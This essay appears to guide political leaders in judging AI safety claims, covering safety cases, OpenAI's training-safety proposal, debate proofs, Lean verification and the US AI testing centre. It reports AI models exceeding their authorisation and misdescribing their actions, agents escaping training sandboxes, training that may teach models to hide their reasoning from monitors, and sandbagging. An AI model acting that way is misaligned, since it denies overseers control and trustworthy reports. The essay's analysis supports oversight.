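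The same chapter describes the pressure on the project team. The ministry wanted its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% within about five years. It also stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a tier of senior officers above the team's leader, George Baber, who said he sometimes felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not excuse them. A political leader who never reads a safety case can still determine, through the budget, how many people have time to read it.

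### Arguing towards a fixed answer

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The people who wrote them set out to show that the equipment was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. He recommended the name "risk case", and agreed with two safety engineers at the University of York that writers should argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". An AI company's staff could make the same mistake by starting from the launch date and looking for tests that support it.

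Length also helps hide a weak argument. Consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and to give the documents what Haddon-Cave called a "thud factor". Minor hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones. Some safety cases presented their arguments in diagrams yards long, which could impress readers without improving the reasoning. A language model can now produce documents this long in minutes, so a thick report is no longer evidence that someone worked hard on it.

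Reviewers can be too friendly even if nobody has bribed them. Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant". He also found that auditors tended to check whether people had followed the procedure, but a safety case can follow the procedure and still be wrong about the aircraft.

A safety case can rest on a false assumption without its author knowing. Many safety arguments for AI rely on reading a model's written reasoning, on the assumption that training has not taught the model to disguise its plans. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let the written reasoning affect the rewards in some training runs, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool. The mistake affected several models up to GPT-5.4. An engineer could have sincerely written "we do not reward or punish the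 model's reasoning" in a safety case for one of them, and the statement would have been false.

OpenAI said it saw no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, and asked METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research to review its analysis. A leader who is told that outsiders have reviewed a company's reasoning should ask for the reviewers' objections in their own words. As QinetiQ's signature shows, he learns very little from the fact that they took part.

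### Why write the argument down

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", and the Nimrod is a good argument for them. The paperwork listed the fatal hazard by number and marked it "Open" and "Unclassified". Someone who knew nothing about aircraft could have counted the open hazards and asked why the work was supposed to be complete. They couldn't have done that if BAE had simply assured the ministry that the Nimrod was safe. The written record also let Haddon-Cave work out who had failed to do what, and name them.

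Critics can challenge a written argument even if they cannot repeat the tests. For example, an outsider with no access to the agent could still point out that the three protections in the tax office's safety case might fail together.

None of this works unless someone hostile can read the document. Counting open hazards would also stop working once its writers expected it, because they could mark hazards as closed, much as the project team marked H73 as tolerable. A leader's staff should therefore pick a few closed hazards at random and ask for the evidence that closed them. It would also help to pay someone to write the case that the system is unsafe, and to ask the people who work with it every day what worries them. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line crews and engineers to have a major role in writing safety cases. At an AI company, the nearest equivalents are probably the engineers who run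 training and respond to alarms at night.

Better rules may not be enough. Years after the Nimrod review, the Military Aviation Authority reported that safety cases for military aircraft were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, after that summer's breaches, OpenAI proposed that AI developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says these documents should ideally be full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly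 as models improve.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documents should cover:

- alignment training: the developer should avoid rewarding models that cheat, track whether they recognise tests, and set levels of test recognition that would block a run
- containment: the developer should have its own models try to break out of the training environment, and keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
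- monitoring: a live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically

Several senior managers would judge each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists as examples a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The performance reviews of managers responsible for a run would cover its safety case and the handling of any incident.

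A veto for each manager is better than a majority vote, because one doubter is enough to stop a run. But all the managers in these examples work for the company that wants the model. The Nimrod safety case had an adviser from another firm, though it made no difference. The performance reviews could also backfire, since managers who answer for incidents have a reason to record fewer of them, just as the Phoenix hospital's managers had a reason to record shorter waiting times.

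The proposal is also narrower than the usual safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an argument about deploying a system. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model by staff or customers. A politician who heard that a new model "has a safety case" could easily assume that the case covered the product.

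A layman can test some of the promises by comparing them with events. Under a time limit OpenAI had set in August, staff were expected to pause whatever had caused a serious alert if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. The September proposal would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, but that would not help if someone acknowledged the alert and then hesitated.

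By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as something it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations about safeguards.

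OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further around the start of December. They proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass certain levels of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce this and what role governments might play. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI published results for its models, but these come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A developer that measures its own progress also influences when it has to produce a safety case.

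### When bad news costs the author something

On the day of OpenAI's proposal, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

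This report went against the company's commercial interest, as a report that found no problems would not have, because shelving the model meant giving up a release. Any outsider can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale in October, but not what the tests found.

How far this should persuade a leader depends on how often OpenAI would have shelved a sound model. Suppose, using invented figures, that it shelves 60% of models with serious faults and 5% of models without them. A leader who had thought serious faults were as likely as not should then be 92% confident that the shelved model had them. If other motives would lead OpenAI to shelve 20% of sound models, the leader should be only 75% confident.

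OpenAI may have had other motives. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have had only a modest cost, because OpenAI had plenty of new products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month. In November OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was "holding back", so it may have postponed some of the revenue without losing it.

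The faults were also commercial problems, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. Jain said the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had faced a choice between persistence and staying within bounds. A company with no interest in alignment might have made the same choice to avoid complaints.

OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. After a summer of breaches, another one could have hurt the share sale, and a company that has just held back a product is more convincing when it asks Congress for safety rules.

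Most of these explanations still require the model to have had real faults. Even a delay that did the company little harm needed a reason, and a company that feared complaints or another breach must have seen something in the model that could cause them. Only a pure publicity exercise would make as much sense with a sound model, and nothing in the public record suggests one. The report of faults is therefore probably true, even if concern for safety was only part of the reason for acting on it.

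OpenAI's pauses in training are weaker evidence of the same kind, because only people with inside access can see that computers are idle, whereas anyone can see that a product is missing from the market. *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a blog post, argues that the pause OpenAI announced in August deserves more weight than AI companies' usual warnings. OpenAI said that its stricter rules had caused significant costs and delays and that, by its own figures, monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

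A leader can learn little about a company's other models from a costly admission about one. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, although the UK AI Security Institute had found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. A company could even sacrifice a minor product so that people would believe its next report that finds no problems. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but a leader should ask for the same evidence about the next model as he would have before the admission. OpenAI could provide some of it by naming the two evaluations and letting an outside group run them on GPT-6.1 Astra and whatever replaces it.

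## A mathematical result: proofs about AI debate

Experts can read the same safety case and disagree about whether it succeeds. A mathematical proof leaves less room for disagreement, because anyone who accepts its assumptions and can follow its steps has to accept its conclusion. But a leader who trusts a "proven guarantee" about an AI system is relying on three claims: that the proof is valid, that the theorem means what its authors say it means, and that real systems meet its assumptions. Research on AI debate shows that the leader would have to check each claim in a different way.

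### Two AI systems and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue about the answer to a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The aim is to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until one side has no reply, rather than compare every destination.

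The method can in principle settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Suppose one system claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. Repeating this on the disputed half leaves a single number after about 20 halvings, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

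Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can get the right answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. They called this an analogy, since the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with a computer program. The approach also depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they left for experiments to test.

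When debaters have limited computing power, a liar can have the advantage. Suppose a system claims that some enormous number is prime, and its opponent runs a quick test showing that it isn't. The liar then splits all the possible divisors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. The opponent knows that one of these subclaims must be false but may be unable to tell which, because finding the divisors of such a large number can take more computing power than any computer has. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

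### What the later theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. One AI system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities:

- The estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
- The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
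- The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these don't fit its earlier probability, and the prover bet in the right direction, the prover wins in proportion to the gap.
- The prover picks one subclaim, and the betting starts again on that, for higher stakes.
- After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that is left, which settles the last and largest bet.

An honest prover can win because a lying estimator must eventually contradict itself or the human judge. A dishonest prover can't win by hiding a flaw in its argument, because the estimator no longer has to find it. If one of four subclaims is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator gives each a 25% chance of being false. The prover can't gain by challenging those estimates unless it knows where the flaw is.

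The theorem covers the point where training has settled down, so that the prover could not do noticeably better by changing its strategy, given that the estimator will respond as well as it can. At that point:

share of questions the prover answers correctly > 1 − 5ε

Here ε is a margin of error. If it is 1%, the prover is right more than 95% of the time. The theorem needs all of these assumptions:

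| Assumption | How a real system could break it |
|---|---|
| The human verdict on the smallest claims is right | Judges may share a bias that the prover learns to exploit |
| The prover knows the answer to every subclaim | It may reach a correct answer by a hunch that it can't break down |
| The argument is stable, so small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion | A long chain of reasoning fails if one link does |
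| The estimator can draw on the prover's own abilities and has somewhat more computing power | It may be a weaker model that misses what the prover knows |
| Training reaches the settled point | It may stop early or settle somewhere else |
| Questions in real use resemble those in training | The guarantee is an average over one set of questions |

A minister can read this table, but will find it harder to see how much error the theorem allows. The second and third assumptions may each fail on at most a share ε ÷ ρ^(d+1) of questions, where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims and d is the number of times the prover breaks a claim down. In one of the paper's examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the sensitivity of the majority verdict is 4. At that sensitivity, if the prover breaks a claim down five times and ε is 1%, the share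 is 0.01 ÷ 4,096. The theorem therefore guarantees 95% correct answers only if each of these two assumptions holds on all but about one question in 410,000.

The paper's abstract calls the two sides' computing effort "comparable". In the same example, the theorem's upper limit on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 410,000 squared, or about 170 billion. An engineer would not expect "comparable" to allow so large a factor, but theorists mostly care how effort grows with the size of the question. The estimator might also need far less effort than the limit allows.

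The protocol rejects an unstable argument even when it is true, so if the stability assumption fails, the method becomes less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and Irving summarized the result in a web forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Beth Barnes commented on the post, praising the technical work but calling the paper's title "a bit misleading". Barnes had described obfuscated arguments in 2020 and wanted a method that could tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones. The paper's July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

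### Whether real debaters and judges fit the theorem

No proof can show that real people and models meet these assumptions, and experimental results so far are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% with the best method of pooling several people's votes. Debate brought weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for AI judges, but only on subjects where researchers can verify the answers.

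These experiments used ordinary debates, not the prover-estimator rules. Guan and Hou describe their study, *When Debate Fails*, as the first full trial of those rules with trained language models, and the title suggests that debate failed in at least some cases. An accuracy of 65% is useful evidence that debate can help people, but it is far below that of the judge in the theorem, who makes no mistakes. Judges might be more accurate in debates that end in much simpler claims.

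Even a successful debate method would cover only some decisions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) limits its argument to settings where a few mistakes are acceptable, and assumes that the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training. A leader deciding whether an AI may control weapons can't accept a few mistakes, and would especially want to know whether the model is underperforming on purpose.

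### What a computer can check

Experts can overlook mistakes in proofs, including proofs about AI safety. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now among its authors, found and fixed the error. A minister who had heard about the earlier theorem would have had no way to notice the mistake.

A proof assistant can catch this kind of error. The best known is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean. A small program at Lean's core then checks that each step follows from the ones before, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A hostile expert can run the same check on another computer without trusting the author.

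An author can still cheat in two simple ways. One is to leave a gap marked with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. The other is to add the hard part as an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can pass Lean's checks while its central theorem depends on such a gap elsewhere in the code. A standard command lists all the assumptions a theorem depends on, so a mathematician on the leader's side could expose either trick in minutes.

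On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many with Lean proofs. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations.

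By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that nobody had yet checked in Lean. A leader could tell the checked results from the unchecked ones without understanding the mathematics.

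A proof that passes Lean is also just as valid if it was the only success in thousands of attempts, whereas a score picked from 27 versions of a chatbot is partly luck. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too, which would help people judge how good the model is.

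### Valid proofs with the wrong description

Lean can't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 mathematical papers into Lean, and four experts compared 494 of the statements with the originals. They found 473 faithful. Lean had accepted the code containing the other 21, and that code had no gaps, so a user who relied on Lean alone would have missed them.

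A Lean proof may also fail to support the document that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². A reader can find the mistake by setting x to 0, which makes the expression 1 but the claimed product −1. When the researchers asked the chatbot to turn this argument into Lean, it wrote a correct proof based on the right formula, which Lean accepted even though the written proof was still wrong.

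Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much more important result. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis and colleagues show that parts of the written proof differ from the Lean version, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A leader's staff would read the written version, which Lean had not checked.

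Experts can leave the steps of these proofs to Lean and concentrate on the theorem and its definitions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing another release of AI-written results, describes these as a small fraction of the whole. In October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Five outside physicists took about two weeks to declare that roughly a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

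But experts can disagree about whether a theorem matches its description. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone". Both men could accept every line of the code, since they are judging what the result amounts to. A politician can't settle this, but before repeating a description of a theorem in public, he can ask whether anyone disputes that description and hear from that person.

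The leader could take another precaution without knowing any mathematics. They could ask an expert who hasn't seen the authors' summary to translate the Lean statement into plain English, then compare the translation with the summary. If the translation contains a condition that the summary leaves out, the leader should ask about it.

### A true theorem that guarantees nothing

Suppose a contractor offers a ministry this theorem: *if the overseer ranks every possible action correctly, a system that always takes the overseer's top-ranked action acts correctly.*

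To prove this, suppose the system took one action when a better one was available. The overseer ranks actions correctly, so it ranked the better one higher. Then the system did not take the top-ranked action, which is a contradiction because it always takes the top-ranked action.

Lean would accept this, and the theorem is true. It is also useless, because the hard part of alignment is getting an overseer that ranks every action correctly, and the theorem simply assumes one. A subordinate can still turn it into a guarantee by shortening it:

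| Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Theorem | If the overseer ranks every action correctly, the system acts correctly |
| Technical summary | Under ideal oversight, the system provably acts correctly |
| Slide for the minister | Correct behaviour: mathematically proven and computer-checked |
| Minister's speech | Experts have proved that this system is safe |

The contractor could truthfully show the minister that Lean accepts the proof, but a better test is to ask what the theorem guarantees if the overseer is occasionally wrong. This theorem guarantees nothing in that case, and occasional errors could matter a great deal. Suppose the overseer wildly overrates one action in 1,000 (an invented figure). A system that searches a million actions for the one the overseer rates highest will come across about 1,000 of these mistakes and will probably choose one of them.

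Theorems are more useful when they specify how much error is allowed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) concerns agents that accept correction and let people switch them off. It proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation when the agent has learned five specified values to within a stated error. A leader can then ask for the measured error in a real model, which the theorem can't supply.

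The prover-estimator theorem's conclusion also goes beyond its assumptions, because the theorem assumes reliable human judgement only on small claims but its conclusion covers large ones. Its weakness is that nobody has shown that real systems meet those assumptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers offer a quantitative safety guarantee with an AI system. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in that world model. The result could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

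Proofs are attractive because they cover every situation in the world model, not only the ones somebody tested. If a proof covers everything the system can do, the system also cannot pass by recognising a test. The strongest objection is that a proof guarantees nothing outside its world model, and a leader who hears the word "guaranteed" may become less careful about what the model leaves out.

Critics object that nobody can specify the physical and social world well enough. No one knows how to write a formula that defines manipulating a voter, for example, whereas engineers can define a safe temperature for a reactor. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, who study AI debate, share part of this concern. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), they note that the standard methods for checking a powerful computer's work need mathematically precise tasks, whereas developers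 mostly learn what people want by asking them to judge examples. Their theorem therefore lets the debaters consult human judgement without anyone having to define it. They verified their main result about inconsistent human judgements in the proof checker Lean, which shows that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but not that real judges satisfy it.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model needn't be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system, and the model can allow for more possibilities than are likely to occur. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software. A proof that assumed the software worked as advertised could have been valid even though the agents got out. A more cautious proof would show that a separate barrier would contain the agents whatever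 the software did.

This answer is good for barriers but weak for persuasion or politics, where a model that allowed for every possible human reaction would rule out almost any useful action. A minister could therefore reasonably ask for a proof that an agent's software blocks every internet address not on an approved list. If an official offers him a proof that the agent will never mislead anyone, he should ask how the theorem defines "mislead".

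## Who controls the tests: the US government's AI testing centre

A leader who can't judge a theorem or a test score can employ people who can. The US government has done so since November 2023, when the Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026, after President Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence", it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of NIST, the national standards agency, which says developers voluntarily let it test their models before release.

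Expert testers help a leader only if their findings reach him unaltered, and the events of 2026 made that uncertain.

### Mythos reaches the White House

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. About 40 organisations got access and used it to look for weaknesses they could repair. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the president and other White House officials, according to the Bulgarian news report *Тръмп е бил запознат със "свръх-възможностите" на най-новия AI на Anthropic* (Dir.bg). The UK AI Security Institute warned that Mythos was a significant step beyond earlier systems because it could find flaws and carry out complex attacks by itself.

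Banks are an obvious target because they run on old software. Reuters' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together* reported that officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met senior bankers to discuss the threat. On 17 April the White House hosted Anthropic's chief executive, although in February Trump had ordered the government to stop using the company's products.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took his worries about the financial system to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. She doesn't normally deal with AI policy, but she was receptive, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Neither needed to know how the AI model Mythos worked to understand what a wave of attacks on banks would mean. No cabinet secretary would have had the same reason to take up an equally alarming finding about a model's hidden goals. The president got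 his briefing from the company that made Mythos, so he had good reason to want testers of his own.

### Two directors and an executive order

Later that month the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. Unnamed people told the Washington Post that he started on a Monday, that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, and that officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic (quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and a spokesman announced that Chris Fall would lead the centre.

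On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The three agencies must consult NIST, the testing centre's parent agency, but NIST doesn't decide which models are covered.

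The classified tests measure hacking skill, so a president told that a model had taken them would still not know whether it pursues the goals its developers intended.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources, who also said the White House had made the centre take down a May announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were working closely together, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

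The centre also had little say in the year's biggest decision about a model. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its Fable and Mythos models went offline for nearly three weeks. The centre seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence. The outcome depended more on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, Wiles and several business leaders.

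Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily. The administration gave no reason for the resignation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

### What the centre went on publishing

The reported halt was not complete. The centre's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined a Chinese model, is dated 8 July but quotes a share value from 17 July, so the centre must have revised or finished it later. On 23 July, the centre and the British institute published a joint paper on another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

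Both papers found American models ahead. This was probably true, and the second paper had a foreign co-author, but it was also what the White House would have liked to hear. The papers don't show whether the centre would have been free to publish the opposite. They included American models only for comparison. The government's own measurement of Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed the banks, was in a table at the back of the report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, where readers could easily miss it. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

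Members of Congress from both parties asked about the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote on 26 June that the administration should let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported a strong role for the NSA, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that businesses had learned about unsafe Chinese models from them (Budd, 2026).

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the two directors' departures and the block on reports. Khanna (2026) wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both men. The administration, however, has never said why Fall left. Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, though the president had told it to study them in his AI plan. A layman can check part of this complaint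 in the table of contents of the GLM-5.2 report, which lists sections on hacking, security and safeguards but none on censorship. The omission has no obvious beneficiary, so the cause may be a shortage of staff.

Also in August, a group of senators asked what standards the government uses when it limits access to a model. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

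On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. The centre still had no permanent director.

| Event | On the record | On the word of unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| Burns leaves, April | The Commerce Department chose Fall instead | The White House removed Burns, and his time at Anthropic was the reason |
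| Halt to publication, June | Nothing | Cairncross and others gave the instruction |
| Fall leaves, July | He resigned, with no reason given | Nothing that explains it |
| Staff answer to the White House, November | The White House did not respond to specific questions | Two former officials described the arrangement |

The unnamed sources may well be right, since several news organisations found their own sources and nobody in government has publicly contradicted them. But officials who talk to reporters during a power struggle usually favour one side, and Axios described such a struggle between Cairncross and Bessent. The Journal's account of the publication halt included complaints that Cairncross was taking too much control.

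### Influence or flattery

There is a good case for bringing the testers closer to the president. In June they had test results, but the people making the decision listened to others. Staff who answer to the White House might be listened to and, as some people told AP, might get more money. Some secrecy is also justified. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same, and developers could train their next model on any test questions the government published.

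Secrecy is easier to justify for test questions and methods than for results. The centre could report that a model completed an attack in 7 of 10 attempts without explaining how it did so.

Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Greater access to the president could make the centre more useful to him, but that would give other officials more reason to influence what it tells him. If the centre published a finding that embarrassed the administration, for example that a leading American model had resisted correction, and its staff kept their jobs, there would be much less reason to worry that it tells the president what he wants to hear. That would be better evidence of its independence than its reporting line.

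### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. AP puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer includes part of a government loan, which brings the American budget to about $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

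| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10–15 million | roughly $80–90 million |
| Published tests in July 2026 | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison | Its own tests of two Chinese models, and the joint paper |
| Flaws credited to it in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Links to the head of government | Reported informal supervision by a White House office | Its technology chief advises the prime minister |

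The last row complicates the usual argument about independence. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the electronic spying agency. The institute is therefore at least as close to its country's leader as the American centre is, yet it still publishes its own test results, so closeness alone doesn't explain the difference in what the public gets to read.

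Britain may find it easier to be candid about test results because most of the models its institute tests come from American and Chinese companies. A bad result therefore rarely embarrasses a British minister or hurts a large British firm. The institute's weakness is a different one: developers choose whether to give it early access, and they could withdraw that access.

### Why rulers get bad information

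A leader can receive slanted advice without asking for it. In *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast considered a manager who can judge a worker's report only by comparing it with what the manager already believes. If he pays more for reports that seem accurate, he also pays more for reports that agree with him, so the worker learns to guess his opinion. A president who can't repeat a test is in the same position. The testing centre's staff can easily guess Trump's opinion, because he has called warnings of an AI takeover "a hoax".

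An adviser's expertise may itself make a ruler nervous. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler whose adviser might join a plot against him. A perceptive adviser can tell which plots will succeed, and he joins exactly those. A mediocre adviser stays loyal because he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, which makes every plot a poor gamble for him.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that three plots in ten would succeed if the adviser joined them. He earns 100 by staying loyal, 200 by joining a plot that succeeds, and nothing if it fails. With no judgement at all, he can expect 0.3 × 200 = 60 from joining, so he stays loyal. If he judges plots correctly a share *q* of the time, the chance that a plot he considers strong really is strong is:

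0.3*q* ÷ (0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*))

Joining is worthwhile when this chance is above one half, which happens when *q* is above 70%. So an adviser who is right 80% of the time is a danger to the ruler, but one who is right 65% of the time is not.

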